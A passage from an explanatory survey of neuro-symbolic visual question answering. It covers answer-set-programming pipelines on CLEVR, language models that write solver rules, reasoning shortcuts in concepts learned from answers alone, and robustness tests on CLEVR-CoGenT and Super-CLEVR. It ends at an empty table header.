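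Yang and colleagues treat the network's outputs as probabilities. The probability of a reading is the product of the probabilities of its labels, shared equally if the same labels lead to more than one answer set. The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the readings that give it. The most probable answer can therefore differ from the answer given by the most probable reading. Suppose two objects each have a 0.6 chance of being red and a 0.4 chance of being blue, and the question is how many are red. The most probable reading has two red objects, with probability 0.36. Two other readings have exactly one red object, and their combined probability is 0.48, so "one" is the most probable answer. The pipeline's penalties, which come from NeurASP's code, would select "two".

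Constraints can also come from general knowledge instead of the question. Yang and colleagues trained a small network to read pictures of Sudoku boards. After 15 training examples, it read an entire board without a mistake only 15% of the time. Ruling out readings that repeat a digit in a row, column or box raised this to 49%. Also requiring the board to have a solution raised it to 71%. This requirement is safe here because a proper Sudoku always has a solution. After 25 examples, the network read every board correctly without the constraints, so they no longer helped.

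### The test on 15,000 questions

Eiter and colleagues compared these systems on 15,000 CLEVR questions. They trained the detector for 25, 50 or 200 epochs (passes through the training images) to get detectors of different quality. They used CLEVR's own functional programs instead of a question parser, so the scores don't include errors in understanding the question. NS-VQA's 99.8% does include those errors, so the scores can't be compared fairly with it.

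The table shows results for the weakest and best detectors. The system dropped boxes with a confidence below 0.25 (the box threshold). The "One label" version keeps only the top class. The last two columns give the accuracy on answered questions, calculated from the other figures, and the total running time.

| Detector | System | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct among answered | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
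| 25 epochs | One label | 64.39% | 17.60% | 18.01% | 78.5% | 84 |
| 25 epochs | Choices, α = 0.5 | 74.12% | 12.29% | 13.59% | 85.8% | 112 |
| 25 epochs | Choices, α = 1.5 | 80.61% | 13.02% | 6.37% | 86.1% | 141 |
| 25 epochs | Choices, α = 2 | 84.09% | 13.52% | 2.39% | 86.1% | 154 |
| 25 epochs | NeurASP | 86.09% | 13.88% | 0.03% | 86.1% | 9,149 |
| 25 epochs | ProbLog | 83.84% | 14.46% | 1.70% | 85.3% | 6,235 |
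| 200 epochs | One label | 97.01% | 1.11% | 1.88% | 98.9% | 87 |
| 200 epochs | Choices, α = 2 | 96.94% | 1.01% | 2.05% | 99.0% | 130 |
| 200 epochs | NeurASP | 98.53% | 1.45% | under 0.1% | 98.5% | 4,364 |
| 200 epochs | ProbLog | 98.33% | 1.14% | 0.53% | 98.9% | 6,463 |

With the weakest detector, choice rules with α = 2 raised the share of correct answers by almost 20 points. The share of wrong answers fell by four points, so the gain didn't come only from guessing on questions the other version left unanswered.

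Raising α from 0.5 to 2 was closer to a trade-off, adding 9.97 percentage points of correct answers and 1.23 of wrong ones. About 89% of the additional answers were right, and accuracy among the answered questions barely changed. Under the Effective Reliability score, which subtracts c points for each wrong answer, α = 2 is better than α = 0.5 only if c is below about 8. This threshold applies to CLEVR, where no question has a false premise.

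With the best detector, the gain vanished. The difference between 97.01% and 96.94% is about ten questions out of 15,000. All settings of α from 0.5 to 2 gave identical results, presumably because the threshold was so high that almost no second label passed. Even at 50 epochs, choices raised accuracy only from 92.93% to 93.17%. The benefit was large only with a clearly undertrained detector, which correctly identified just 71% of the objects.

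Eiter and colleagues suggest that the method should also help when noise or a change of lighting affects a well-trained detector, but they didn't test this. It may not, because the threshold comes from validation images and will be high for a good detector on clean images. If every score in a dark picture drops below the threshold, the fallback keeps only the top label, and the solver has no alternatives. A designer could set k to 2 or recompute the threshold on dark images, but would have to know that the pictures had changed.

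When Eiter and colleagues raised the box threshold to 0.50, the weakest detector correctly identified only 44% of the objects. The one-label version fell to 42.33% correct, while the version with choice rules still reached 82.65%. That gap seems too large if both versions received the same boxes, because choice rules can relabel a box but can't restore one that the detector has dropped. Eiter and colleagues don't discuss this gap.

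NeurASP answered almost every question and got the most right. With the best detector, its share of correct answers was 1.59 points higher than that of the α = 2 version, and its share of wrong answers was 0.44 points higher. It is therefore the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than about 3.6 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

Much of that lead had little to do with the detector's second choices. When Eiter and colleagues set every score except the top one to zero, NeurASP still got 98.33% right with the best detector. Its choice rules still listed all 96 classes, so it could presumably use a label with a score of zero when the top labels gave no answer. With the weakest detector, this version left only 0.87% of the questions unanswered, but 23.51% of its answers were wrong, compared with 13.88% when NeurASP had the full scores.

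Considering every class takes the solver longer because it has more combinations of labels to search, even though it doesn't check them one by one. Ten objects have 1,024 combinations with two possible labels each and about 7 × 10^19 with 96. With the weakest detector, NeurASP needed about 0.6 seconds per question and the α = 2 version about 0.01. ProbLog couldn't handle 96 classes on the team's hardware, so its figures are for the top three classes only. At α = 2.5, the pipeline's own running time with the weakest detector jumped from 154 to 3,656 seconds, probably because the threshold had fallen to zero or close to it. A designer therefore can't simply set α high to be safe, although a half-second wait may be acceptable for a single user.

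Some of the remaining errors may come from the rules. The rule for "left" compares the horizontal positions of two boxes in the image, but CLEVR defines direction on the ground plane of the three-dimensional scene. The two definitions can give different results when the objects are at different depths.

### Deciding when not to answer

The pipeline returns no answer only when no permitted reading leads to one, so it answers "What colour is the cylinder?" even if the scores are 0.48 and 0.47. A better rule could use the penalties to abstain whenever the gap between the best answer and the next is too small. In the cylinder example, the gap of 539 between blue and red corresponds to odds of only 1.7 to 1. Eiter and colleagues used the penalties only to choose an answer.

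End-to-end models can also abstain by withholding any answer whose confidence score is below a cut-off, but they are often confident when they are wrong. Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2025) address this in *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* by training the model to learn a mean and a variance for each weight instead of a single value. To answer a question, their method draws 64 sets of weights at random, runs the model with each, and averages the resulting probabilities. The confidence score is the chosen answer's average probability minus its standard deviation across the 64 runs, so disagreement between runs lowers the score.

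They tested this on Goyal and colleagues' balanced dataset of questions about photographs. With ordinary training, their largest model, BEiT-3 large, could answer 32.15% of the questions with an error rate of at most 1%. The new method raised this to 37.05%, while overall accuracy stayed at about 79%. Running the model once, with the mean weights, gave 35.35%, so at least half of the gain needs no extra computation at answer time. With a perfect confidence score, the model could answer about 79% of the questions at that error rate. Wieczorek and colleagues acknowledge that overconfidence remains a problem.

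With its best detector, the ASP pipeline answered 98% of its questions with an error rate of about 1%. But it worked on images of rendered solids, with correct programs and a vocabulary of 96 classes, so this result is not evidence that solvers are better at abstaining. A fair comparison would require testing both kinds of system on the same photographs.

### Objects that are out of sight

A solver can also reason about an object that the detector could not see. Abraham, Alirezaie and De Raedt (2024) built the *CLEVR-POC* dataset for this purpose. They divide each CLEVR-style scene into four regions and generate it to obey constraints such as "all objects in region 0 are cubes or cylinders" or "there are exactly two small objects in region 2". They then render the picture with one object removed and ask about that object's colour, size, shape or material. The correct answer is the set of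 all values that the constraints and the visible objects allow.

In their introduction's example, every cup in a room is red, green or blue, and only one is green. A camera sees the green cup and all but one of the others. In ASP, a choice rule gives the hidden cup exactly one colour. One constraint rules out colours other than red, green and blue, and another rules out a second green cup. Two answer sets remain, one where the hidden cup is red and one where it is blue, so the answer is "red or blue". Giving both colours is more useful than abstaining and avoids the false certainty of picking one.

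There are about 30 sets of constraints in the dataset, and each question comes with the set that applies to its scene. A model can't just memorise one set of rules during training. Abraham and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the full set of possible values:

| System | Exactly correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 translates the question, ASP solver answers | 92.5% to 95.5% |
| GPT-4 alone, with a description of the scene and the constraints | 46.3% |
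| Trained classifier using CLIP, a vision-language model, with the constraints in English | 6.0% to 22.8% |
| NS-VQA's parser, ASP solver answers | 2.0% to 23.1% |

The ranges cover datasets of 2,000, 6,000 and 12,000 examples. The first row doesn't measure the solver's reasoning, because the same solver produced the correct answers. Abraham and colleagues also assumed perfect perception in both GPT-4 tests. With a correct scene and a correct translation the solver can't fail, so the 5% to 8% shortfall comes from translation errors. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and its 46.3% is a poor guide to what current models can do alone.

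The system in the last row uses the same solver but does badly because its parser produced the wrong programs. After supervised training on about 2,000 examples, NS-VQA's parser wrote the correct program for 50.4% of the questions. Further training with REINFORCE, which rewards only the final answer, reduced that to zero. REINFORCE had worked well for NS-VQA on CLEVR, although Abraham and colleagues report that program accuracy fell there too when the programs were in ASP. GPT-4 needed only 28 example translations in its prompt.

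### Who writes the rules?

Someone has to write the rules that define each operation for the solver. ASP researchers call this set of rules a theory, and one recent version has 72 rules for CLEVR and 60 for GQA. A new type of question usually requires new rules, and few people know ASP. In *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering*, Eiter, Higuera Ruiz and Oetsch (2026) have a large language model write the rules.

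Their method starts with a theory that can't yet handle some questions and a few examples, each with a scene, a question and the correct answer. For each example, the solver checks whether the theory gives the right answer. If it doesn't, the method prompts the language model in three ways. One prompt asks for five alternative sets of rules, and the other two ask the model to reason step by step before writing any. The solver then tests each suggestion:

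1. If the rules contain a syntax error, the model gets the error message and tries to fix it.
2. If the rules give a wrong answer, the model gets both the wrong and the correct answer and tries again.
3. If the new theory fails on any example that the method has already used, the method rejects the suggestion.

The tests catch mistakes such as a suggested rule that was meant to check whether an object has a given attribute but worked only if the object was burnt.

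To measure success, the team took a correct theory, deleted every rule that mentioned one operation, and let the method restore it. They repeated this for a range of operations on CLEVR, GQA and a dataset of questions about maps that resemble transit networks. The method usually needed only a handful of examples. These are the average accuracies of the restored theories:

| Language model | GQA | CLEVR | Transit maps |
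|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.89% | 100% | 98.45% |
| GPT-4o | 99.18% | 99.38% | 97.28% |
| DeepSeek | 99.54% | 97.96% | 88.54% |
| Mistral Large | 99.00% | 98.74% | 87.17% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.45% | 94.07% | 86.76% |

These averages overstate how well the weaker models did. When a model produced no usable rules, the team recorded the accuracy of the damaged theory, which can still be high if few questions use the missing operation. Llama 3 failed to produce rules for most of the transit-map operations, yet it averages 86.76%. The task is also easier than real maintenance, because the rest of the theory is known to be correct and its style shows the model what to write. The scenes and questions had no errors, so a wrong answer always meant the rules were wrong. If a real detector misread the picture, the method might change a correct rule.

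In a second project, *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models*, Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei (2026) started without an existing theory. They gave language-model agents an empty file, 100 training examples, access to the solver and one hour to write one. They tested each finished theory on 200 other questions, again with perfect scenes and programs, and averaged three runs per model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all reached 100% on CLEVR. The models' scores ranged from 92.8% to 98.8% on GQA, and from 92.7% to 95.3% on CLEVRER, a dataset of questions about colliding objects in short videos.

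Other models did much worse. GPT-5 scored 98.7% on CLEVR but 41.8% on GQA, where its score rose to 50.2% when it wrote the theory in a single attempt without testing it. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b never wrote a theory. Stronger models have come out since, so the results are more useful as a sign that the task is feasible than as a ranking.

The handwritten theory for GQA scored only 77.5% in this test, well below the best agents. This is surprising because Eiter, Higuera Ruiz and Oetsch describe their own GQA theory as always correct when the scene and program are correct. The two theories differ slightly in size, at 57 and 60 rules, so they may be different versions, or the data may have been in a different format. The scoring was also generous for questions with open-ended answers, such as colours and names, because a theory's response counted as correct if the right answer appeared in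 any of its answer sets, even alongside wrong ones. Yes-or-no questions required a single answer.

If the executor is exact, a wrong answer must come from the scene table or the program. Machine-written rules weaken this guarantee because they can contain errors too. A theory that scores 98.8% on perfect inputs still fails on about one question in 80. Higuera Ruiz and colleagues found that GPT-5's theories gave no answer about as often as they gave a wrong one. A missing answer is easy to notice and usually points to a missing rule. For the three best models, most of the remaining failures were wrong answers, which people can detect only by checking them against labelled examples or reading the rules. Reading the rules is feasible but slow, because Opus wrote an average of 343 for GQA, six times as many as the handwritten theory contains.

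## Do the symbols mean what their names say?

NS-VQA and the 2022 ASP pipeline both needed thousands of pictures with labelled objects. Answers to questions are usually easier to collect than such labels, so many neuro-symbolic systems learn their concepts from answers alone. During training, such a system sees no objects labelled "red". It only gets feedback on whether the answers it computed with its own version of "red" were correct, so "red" could end up meaning something else.

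### Learning concepts from answers

NS-VQA's parser learns its discrete choices by trial and error. For concepts, designers more often have the program's operations produce graded scores instead of discrete choices, so that ordinary training can adjust the concepts gradually.

The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known VQA system of this kind. A pretrained detector finds the objects in a CLEVR picture without classifying them, and a network turns each object into a vector. Each concept, such as "red" or "cube", also has a learned vector. The more similar an object's vector is to the vector for "red", the higher the probability the system assigns to the object being red.

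The program then runs on these probabilities. It represents a set of objects as a list of weights between 0 and 1. A filter gives each object the smaller of its current weight and its probability of having the attribute, "exist" returns the largest weight, and "count" adds the weights up. Suppose three objects have probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 of being red, and 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3 of being cubes. After both filters their weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, so the count of red cubes is 1.1. If the correct answer is 2, training raises all three weights. It raises the second object's weight by raising its probability of being red, since that was the smaller of its two probabilities.

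The Concept Learner also learns its question parser from answers, using REINFORCE. Mao and colleagues start training with simple questions about single objects and add relations and longer questions later, so that the model doesn't have to learn both the parser and the concepts from hard questions at the start.

DeepProbLog and NeurASP replace these soft operations with exact probabilities. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, review this family of methods. Leaving out a normalising constant, the probability of an answer y for a picture x is

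P(y | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) · [c entails y]

The sum is over every possible assignment c of concepts to the objects, and the bracket is 1 if the rules derive y from c and 0 otherwise. Training maximises the average log P(y | x) of the correct answers. The network's outputs appear in the sum as ordinary numbers, so we can calculate how a small change in each one would affect the probability of the correct answer.

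This sum can be very long, so DeepProbLog first compiles the rules into a more compact formula that gives the same total. In the worst case, this is still too slow.

For example, a system with two colour symbols, red and blue, might give object A a 0.6 chance of being red and object B a 0.3 chance. It is asked whether A and B have the same colour, and the correct answer is yes. Two assignments give that answer, both red (0.18) and both blue (0.28), for a total of 0.46. Training raises this total by pushing A towards blue, because B is probably blue, and B towards red, because A is probably red. The push on A is stronger, so if training continues on this question alone, both objects end up labelled blue. The calculation never uses their real colours, so if both objects are actually red, the system learns to answer correctly while labelling them blue.

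### Right answers from wrong concepts

Marconato and colleagues call it a reasoning shortcut when a system's answers are accurate and obey the rules but its concepts don't match what their names mean.

Suppose every training question asks whether two objects share a colour, and the objects come in all eight CLEVR colours. A system could use the symbol "red" for blue things, "blue" for green things and so on. As long as each real colour gets its own symbol, two objects have the same symbol exactly when they have the same colour, so every answer is correct. There are 8! = 40,320 ways to assign the eight symbols, and all but the intended one are shortcuts, which leaves 40,319. More questions of the same type would not rule any of them out.

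Questions that name colours remove this freedom. If the symbol "red" stands for another colour, the system will answer "Is the cube red?" wrongly for some pictures. Once such questions fix the meaning of one symbol, 5,040 assignments remain. Fixing three leaves 120, and fixing seven leaves one, because the last colour must take the last symbol. CLEVR has many questions that filter by a named colour or ask for one, and this is a large part of why the Concept Learner can learn meaningful colours there without labels.

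In Marconato and colleagues' main example, a network predicts from a dashcam picture whether there is a pedestrian, a red light or a green light. The car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. It still stops every time it should if the network swaps these two concepts, or if the network reports a red light whenever it detects either one. Unlike some shortcuts, these remain possible even if the training data contain every combination of pedestrians and lights.

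The swap does no harm if the system only ever decides when to stop, under the same rule, but it can be dangerous when the concepts are reused. Suppose an engineer installs the same network in an ambulance and adds a rule that it may pass red lights in an emergency. In an emergency, the ambulance would then drive on when there are people in the road. The swap also makes the system's explanations wrong, since it would give a red light as its reason for stopping for a pedestrian.

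### What makes shortcuts possible

The number of shortcuts in a task depends on the rules, the training data, the loss (the quantity that training minimises) and the range of functions the network can learn.

The rules have the most direct effect on whether the symbols mean what their names say. Suppose there are two yes-or-no concepts, C₁ and C₂, coded as 1 and 0. If the answer is 2C₁ + C₂, each of the four combinations gives a different answer, so correct answers imply correct concepts. If the answer is "C₁ or C₂", three combinations give the same answer, so the system can confuse them and still answer correctly.

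Even when the rules could distinguish the concepts, the examples may not cover enough cases to do so. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to read handwritten digits from their sums. If it only sees 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, it can get both sums right while reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading, because the first sum fixes 5 and the other digits follow. Poor coverage would also make the colour example worse, because the system can use a single symbol for red and brown if no question compares a red object with a brown one.

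An extra term in the loss can penalise some wrong concepts even when they lead to correct answers. For example, a designer can require the system to redraw the picture from its concepts, which is difficult if it uses one symbol for two things that look different.

The figure of 40,320 assumes that the same network processes each object separately. A network that processes both objects together could assign colours to whole pairs. If M assignments lead to the same answer, such a network can rearrange or merge them in M^M ways. Eight ordered pairs of colours give "same" and 56 give "different", so there are 8⁸ × 56⁵⁶, or about 10¹⁰⁵, possibilities. By the same formula, the simplified driving task has 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542 shortcuts, since seven of the eight combinations of its three concepts mean "stop".

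These counts cover only shortcuts in which each true concept always maps to the same learned one. A network could also spread its probability for a true concept over several learned ones. For methods based on exact probabilities, such as DeepProbLog, these mixed shortcuts can exist only if fixed ones do, so if there are no fixed shortcuts, a network that fits the answers perfectly must have the right concepts.

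Another result gives a quick test for systems that apply the same network to each of k objects. A task passes if giving all k objects the same concept leads to a different answer for each concept. Sums pass, since 3 + 3 and 4 + 4 differ, but "Do they share a colour?" fails because the answer is yes for every colour. If a task passes and the answer error is small, the concept error is at most proportional to the k-th root of the answer error. This is a weak guarantee for a finite amount of training. With two objects and a proportionality constant of 1, wrong answers on 1% of questions would still allow 10% of the concepts to be wrong.

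Designers sometimes let the system learn the rules as well, which gives it more ways to reach correct answers with the wrong concepts. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that must decide whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training data never include an even digit followed by an odd one. The system can reach perfect accuracy by reducing each digit to 1 for odd or 0 for even and subtracting the second from the first. Both its concepts and its rule are wrong, and it fails when an even digit comes before an odd one. Bortolotti and colleagues found that remedies for ordinary shortcuts often failed when the system also had to learn the rules.

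### Checking the rules before training

Anyone who knows the rules and the training examples can look for shortcuts before training a network. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats this search as a puzzle like Sudoku, in which the unknowns are the names of the network's outputs and the constraints are the rules and examples. If the intended naming is the only solution, there are no shortcuts.

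In the first example, four outputs should mean 0, 1, 2 and 3, in that order. The only constraints are that the first and last add up to 3 and that the middle two do as well. Eight one-to-one assignments of these numbers to the outputs satisfy both constraints, and all but the intended one are shortcuts.

Takemura and colleagues trace shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints, which are changes of naming that leave every constraint satisfied. They prove that ruling out shortcuts requires every swap of two names to break a constraint, but show that this condition isn't sufficient. Suppose three outputs should mean 0, 1 and 2, and the constraints require each to be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two names breaks a constraint, but changing 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 0 leaves them all satisfied.

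They therefore use an answer-set solver to run the full check. A choice rule gives each output one name, the constraints remove namings that contradict the rules, and one more constraint excludes the intended naming. Any answer set that remains is a shortcut. They applied this to eight tasks from rsbench, a benchmark suite from 2024 that was designed to measure shortcuts. These are five of the results:

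| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts | One-to-one shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half (sums of digits from 0 to 4) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd (sums of two even or two odd digits) | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| CLE4EVR (CLEVR-style scenes) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 |
| Kandinsky (patterns of shapes and colours) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more |

The solver stopped counting at 10,000. For the last three tasks, Takemura and colleagues used only two to eight made-up examples as constraints, and they also simplified the Kandinsky task. The full training data could rule out many of these shortcuts, so the large counts don't show how ambiguous the real tasks are. A count of zero is more informative, because adding data cannot create a shortcut. The analysis also can't predict whether a network will learn an available shortcut.

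When the check finds a shortcut, a repair procedure assigns the correct label to one output that is misnamed under the shortcut, then checks again. MNIST-Half needed only one label, even when the naming was not required to be one-to-one. BDD-OIA needed labels for all 21 outputs, which amounts to naming every concept by hand. Finding the smallest set of labels is NP-hard in general, but each check took about half a second or less. The smallest set is easy to work out in the eight-colour example, where someone has to identify seven colours.

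### What trained networks learn

The shortcuts in MNIST-EvenOdd can be counted by hand. The system sees pairs of handwritten digits and learns from their sums. The even pairs in training are 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8. If the network reads 0 as some number t, it must read 6 as 6 − t to get the first sum right. The other sums then require it to read 4 as 4 + t, 8 as 8 − t and 2 as 2 + t. Any t from 0 to 5 works, so the even digits have six possible readings, and if t isn't 0, all five digits are read wrongly. The odd digits also have six possible readings. That gives 36 combinations, of which one is correct and the other 35 are shortcuts, matching the count in the table.

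Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained several systems on this task and measured concept accuracy and task accuracy separately. Besides DeepProbLog, they used Logic Tensor Networks, which replace true and false with degrees of truth, and Semantic Loss, which penalises a network during training when its concepts contradict the correct answer. The table gives averages over ten runs, with and without their prototype method. Kand-Logic is their version of the Kandinsky task, where the system sees three images with three shapes each and decides whether all three images share a pattern.

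| Task | System | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Concept accuracy with prototypes | Task accuracy with prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog | 8% | 87% | 97% | 98% |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Semantic Loss | 8% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Logic Tensor Networks | 13% | 61% | 95% | 91% |
| Kand-Logic | DeepProbLog | 39% | 50% | 94% | 99% |
| Kand-Logic | Semantic Loss | 35% | 50% | 92% | 88% |
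| Kand-Logic | Logic Tensor Networks | 36% | 50% | 91% | 79% |

DeepProbLog got 87% of the sums right while misreading 92% of the digits. Guessing would have got about 10% of the digits right, so the network read them no better than chance, and it could only get most sums right by misreading the digits consistently. The 99% for Semantic Loss is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because after training it predicts the answer directly from the network and no longer applies the rules.

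Without prototypes, the systems failed differently on Kand-Logic. The task has a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would give 50%. These systems hadn't learned the task at all, even through a shortcut. Prototypes helped here too, but by making the task learnable.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to label some concepts. This always reduces the number of shortcuts, but a flexible enough network can fit the labelled combinations and still get others wrong, so in the worst case people would have to label every combination. A vision-language model could supply labels with less human effort, but some would be wrong.

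Training on several tasks at once needs more answers but no concept labels. How many shortcuts it removes depends on the tasks. In the example with only 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, also asking for the product of the two digits removes every shortcut, but asking whether the first digit is larger leaves some. For VQA, the equivalent is to use varied questions, including ones that name every concept.

Reconstruction, where the system has to redraw its input from the concepts, needs no labels. However, it needs a second network, and redrawing a real street scene from a few concepts is very hard. It also prevents the system from merging concepts but not from swapping their names. All 40,320 one-to-one assignments of names to the eight colours would pass, because each keeps the colours distinct and the second network can learn to draw "red" objects in blue.

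Andolfi and Giunchiglia classify images using prototypes, which need only a few labels. They train a network to turn each image into a vector, and each concept's prototype is the average of the vectors of its labelled examples. The probability that a new image shows a concept falls with its vector's squared distance from that prototype. Training alternates between classifying the labelled examples and getting the answers right. When an answer is wrong, the correction moves the image's vector mainly with respect to prototypes that are already close, so the network is unlikely to start classifying a digit that looks like a 4 as a 9 just because that would fix the sum.

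In theory, labelling one example per concept removes as many shortcuts as labelling every example of those concepts. The proof assumes that images of the same concept form a clear cluster, which is often hard to achieve.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared the remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd. The entropy method in the table rewards a system for using all concepts about equally often.

| Remedy | Concept labels | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
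|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 8% | 8% | 13% |
| Reconstruction | none | 17% | 1% | 14% |
| Entropy | none | 1% | 1% | 55% |
| Labels for two digits | every 4 and 9 | 1% | 30% | 26% |
| All three of these | every 4 and 9 | 98% | 40% | 95% |
| Pretraining on labelled digits | one image per digit, plus altered copies | 64% | 52% | 51% |
| Prototypes | one image per digit | 97% | 98% | 95% |

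The figures are concept accuracies. Prototypes were the only remedy in this table that worked for all three systems. Pretraining on the same ten labelled images helped much less, and its results varied between runs with a standard deviation of more than 20 points. For Semantic Loss, however, prototypes lowered the F1 score for the sums, which combines precision and recall, from 0.99 to 0.74, although task accuracy barely changed.

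DeepProbLog still got 99% of the digits wrong when trained with labels for 4s and 9s. This is surprising because, by the calculation above, these labels should remove all 35 shortcuts. Reading 4 correctly forces t to be 0 and so fixes all the even digits, and reading 9 correctly does the same for the odd ones. Task accuracy was only 75%, so the model hadn't found any perfect solution. Training may have got stuck, or the network may have read both digits together, which would allow more shortcuts. Either way, removing shortcuts in theory doesn't guarantee that training will find the right concepts.

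Prototypes also depend on having an example of every concept. On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog's F1 score for concepts was 0.94 with examples of all six shapes and colours, 0.65 with one missing and 0.42 with two missing.

They did much worse on real driving pictures. With 126 labelled images from BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog's concept F1 score rose from 0.08 to 0.16, which is still very poor, and task accuracy fell from 77% to 63%. Some of the 21 concepts appear in about 1% of the pictures. The labels are also an unreliable guide to what the concepts mean. Andolfi and Giunchiglia show a picture of pedestrians crossing the road that lacks the pedestrian label because the car had stopped for a red light. In this dataset, "pedestrian" means something closer to "pedestrian who made the car stop".

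If none of these remedies is enough, a system can still signal which of its concepts are ambiguous. Marconato and colleagues describe a method, bears, that trains five to ten networks and pushes them toward different solutions. The networks give similar predictions for concepts that the answers determine, such as the green light in the driving example. Their predictions differ for pedestrians and red lights, which the answers don't determine, so the average is uncertain. People can use this uncertainty to see which concepts not to trust and where a label would be most useful, but the method doesn't correct any concepts and requires training several networks instead of one.

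A single network usually can't represent this kind of uncertainty, because most systems predict each concept independently. If two objects share a colour that could be either red or blue, the system should predict a 50% chance that both are red and a 50% chance that both are blue. Two independent 50% predictions would also give a 50% chance that the colours differ, which contradicts the known answer. Training on answers therefore favours a confident choice, even if it is arbitrary. A newer method, NeSyDM, avoids this by using a diffusion model to predict the concepts step by step, so later predictions can depend on earlier ones. It needs only one network and did as well as bears or better in tests.

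### Which systems are at risk?

The risk is greatest for systems that learn their concepts from answers alone, especially if the training questions are all of a few types. It depends on the training method, not the solver, because all the rule-based methods that Marconato and colleagues analyse have the same shortcuts for a given task. DeepProbLog and NeurASP are at risk when they train a network from answers, but not when they only reason over the outputs of a detector trained with labels. The Concept Learner is at risk in principle, though CLEVR's varied questions largely protect it.

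Symbols from NS-VQA's vision component and the detector in the 2022 ASP pipeline are much more likely to mean what their names say, because training penalised every wrong label directly. These components can still learn to rely on the wrong visual cue, as one detector trained on labelled data did when it inferred shape from colour. The risk of a mismatch is higher for NS-VQA's question parser, because the second stage of its training rewards any program that gives the right answer.

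Task accuracy can't reveal a shortcut, so the simplest check is to label the concepts in a small sample of pictures and compare those labels with the system's. Without labels, a designer can train several copies of the system and see whether they agree on the concepts. If they disagree, the answers don't determine the concepts. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the copies may have learned the same shortcut.

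## Are split systems more robust when pictures or questions change?

A program executor applies the same rules to every scene table, so unfamiliar pictures or wording can't make it less accurate. But they can cause errors in the networks that produce the table and the program. A split system is more robust than an end-to-end model only if those networks handle the change better than a single network would, or if people can repair them more easily.

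### Familiar shapes in unfamiliar colours

In CLEVR-CoGenT, a version of CLEVR, cubes are limited to four colours and cylinders to four others in condition A. The two shapes swap colours in condition B, while spheres can have any colour in both. Yi and colleagues trained NS-VQA on condition A and compared it with two end-to-end models, SA and FiLM, and two module networks, IEP and TbD-net. They also report how each system performed after further training on condition B.

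| System | A | B | A, after training on B | B, after training on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 80.3% | 68.7% | 75.7% | 75.8% |
| FiLM | 98.3% | 78.8% | 81.1% | 96.9% |
| IEP | 96.6% | 73.7% | 76.1% | 92.7% |
| TbD-net | 98.8% | 75.4% | 96.9% | 96.3% |
| NS-VQA | 99.8% | 63.9% | 64.9% | 98.9% |
| NS-VQA with greyscale shape network | 99.6% | 98.4% | – | – |

NS-VQA did best on condition A and worst on condition B. Yi and colleagues traced the failure to the network that recognises attributes, which had learned to infer shape from colour. In condition A a red object is never a cube, so for red objects the network only had to tell cylinders from spheres. Training with correct shape labels didn't prevent this, because the colour cue was always consistent with the labels.

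Having separate components made the fault easy to find. When Yi and colleagues combined the same question parser with an image parser trained on ordinary CLEVR pictures, accuracy on condition B was 99.7%, so the question parser and executor did not cause the fault. They then trained a separate shape network on greyscale images, and the system reached 98.4% on condition B without training on any pictures from it. This remedy is harder to apply to an end-to-end model, which needs colour to answer questions about colour. The remedy also depends on someone realising that colour is the misleading cue.

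Retraining takes less insight. After training on 1,000 labelled pictures from condition B, NS-VQA scored 98.9% there but only 64.9% on condition A, so retraining had mostly replaced one bias with the other. Training on a mixture of 4,000 pictures from A and 1,000 from B gave 99.6% and 99.0%. Neither repair needed new questions or programs. The rival models received 3,000 images and 30,000 questions from condition B, and TbD-net ended above 96% on both conditions. Yi and colleagues didn't report results for the rivals on a mixture, which might have helped them too.

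### Harder pictures and rarer objects

In *Super-CLEVR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) replaced CLEVR's solids with 21 models of cars, buses, motorbikes, bicycles and aeroplanes. They varied the pictures and questions in four ways to measure the effect of each change separately. They tested FiLM, the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, NS-VQA and mDETR, an end-to-end model pretrained on 1.3 million image-text pairs.

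They also built a probabilistic version of NS-VQA, P-NSVQA. It keeps the detector's confidence in each class and attribute, and treats a relation such as "left of" as more likely the further apart the two objects are. Each step of the program passes on these probabilities instead of a single choice, and the system picks the answer with the highest product over all the steps. Like the choice rules in the ASP pipeline, this allows a later step to change the detector's first choice. P-NSVQA raised accuracy on ordinary Super-CLEVR pictures from 92.80% to 95.76%.

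The table covers three of the changes, with a demanding case of each. Each cell gives accuracy on test data like the training data, then accuracy after the change.

| Model | Plain to textured vehicles | Wordy to minimal questions | Common concepts become rare |
|---|---|---|---|
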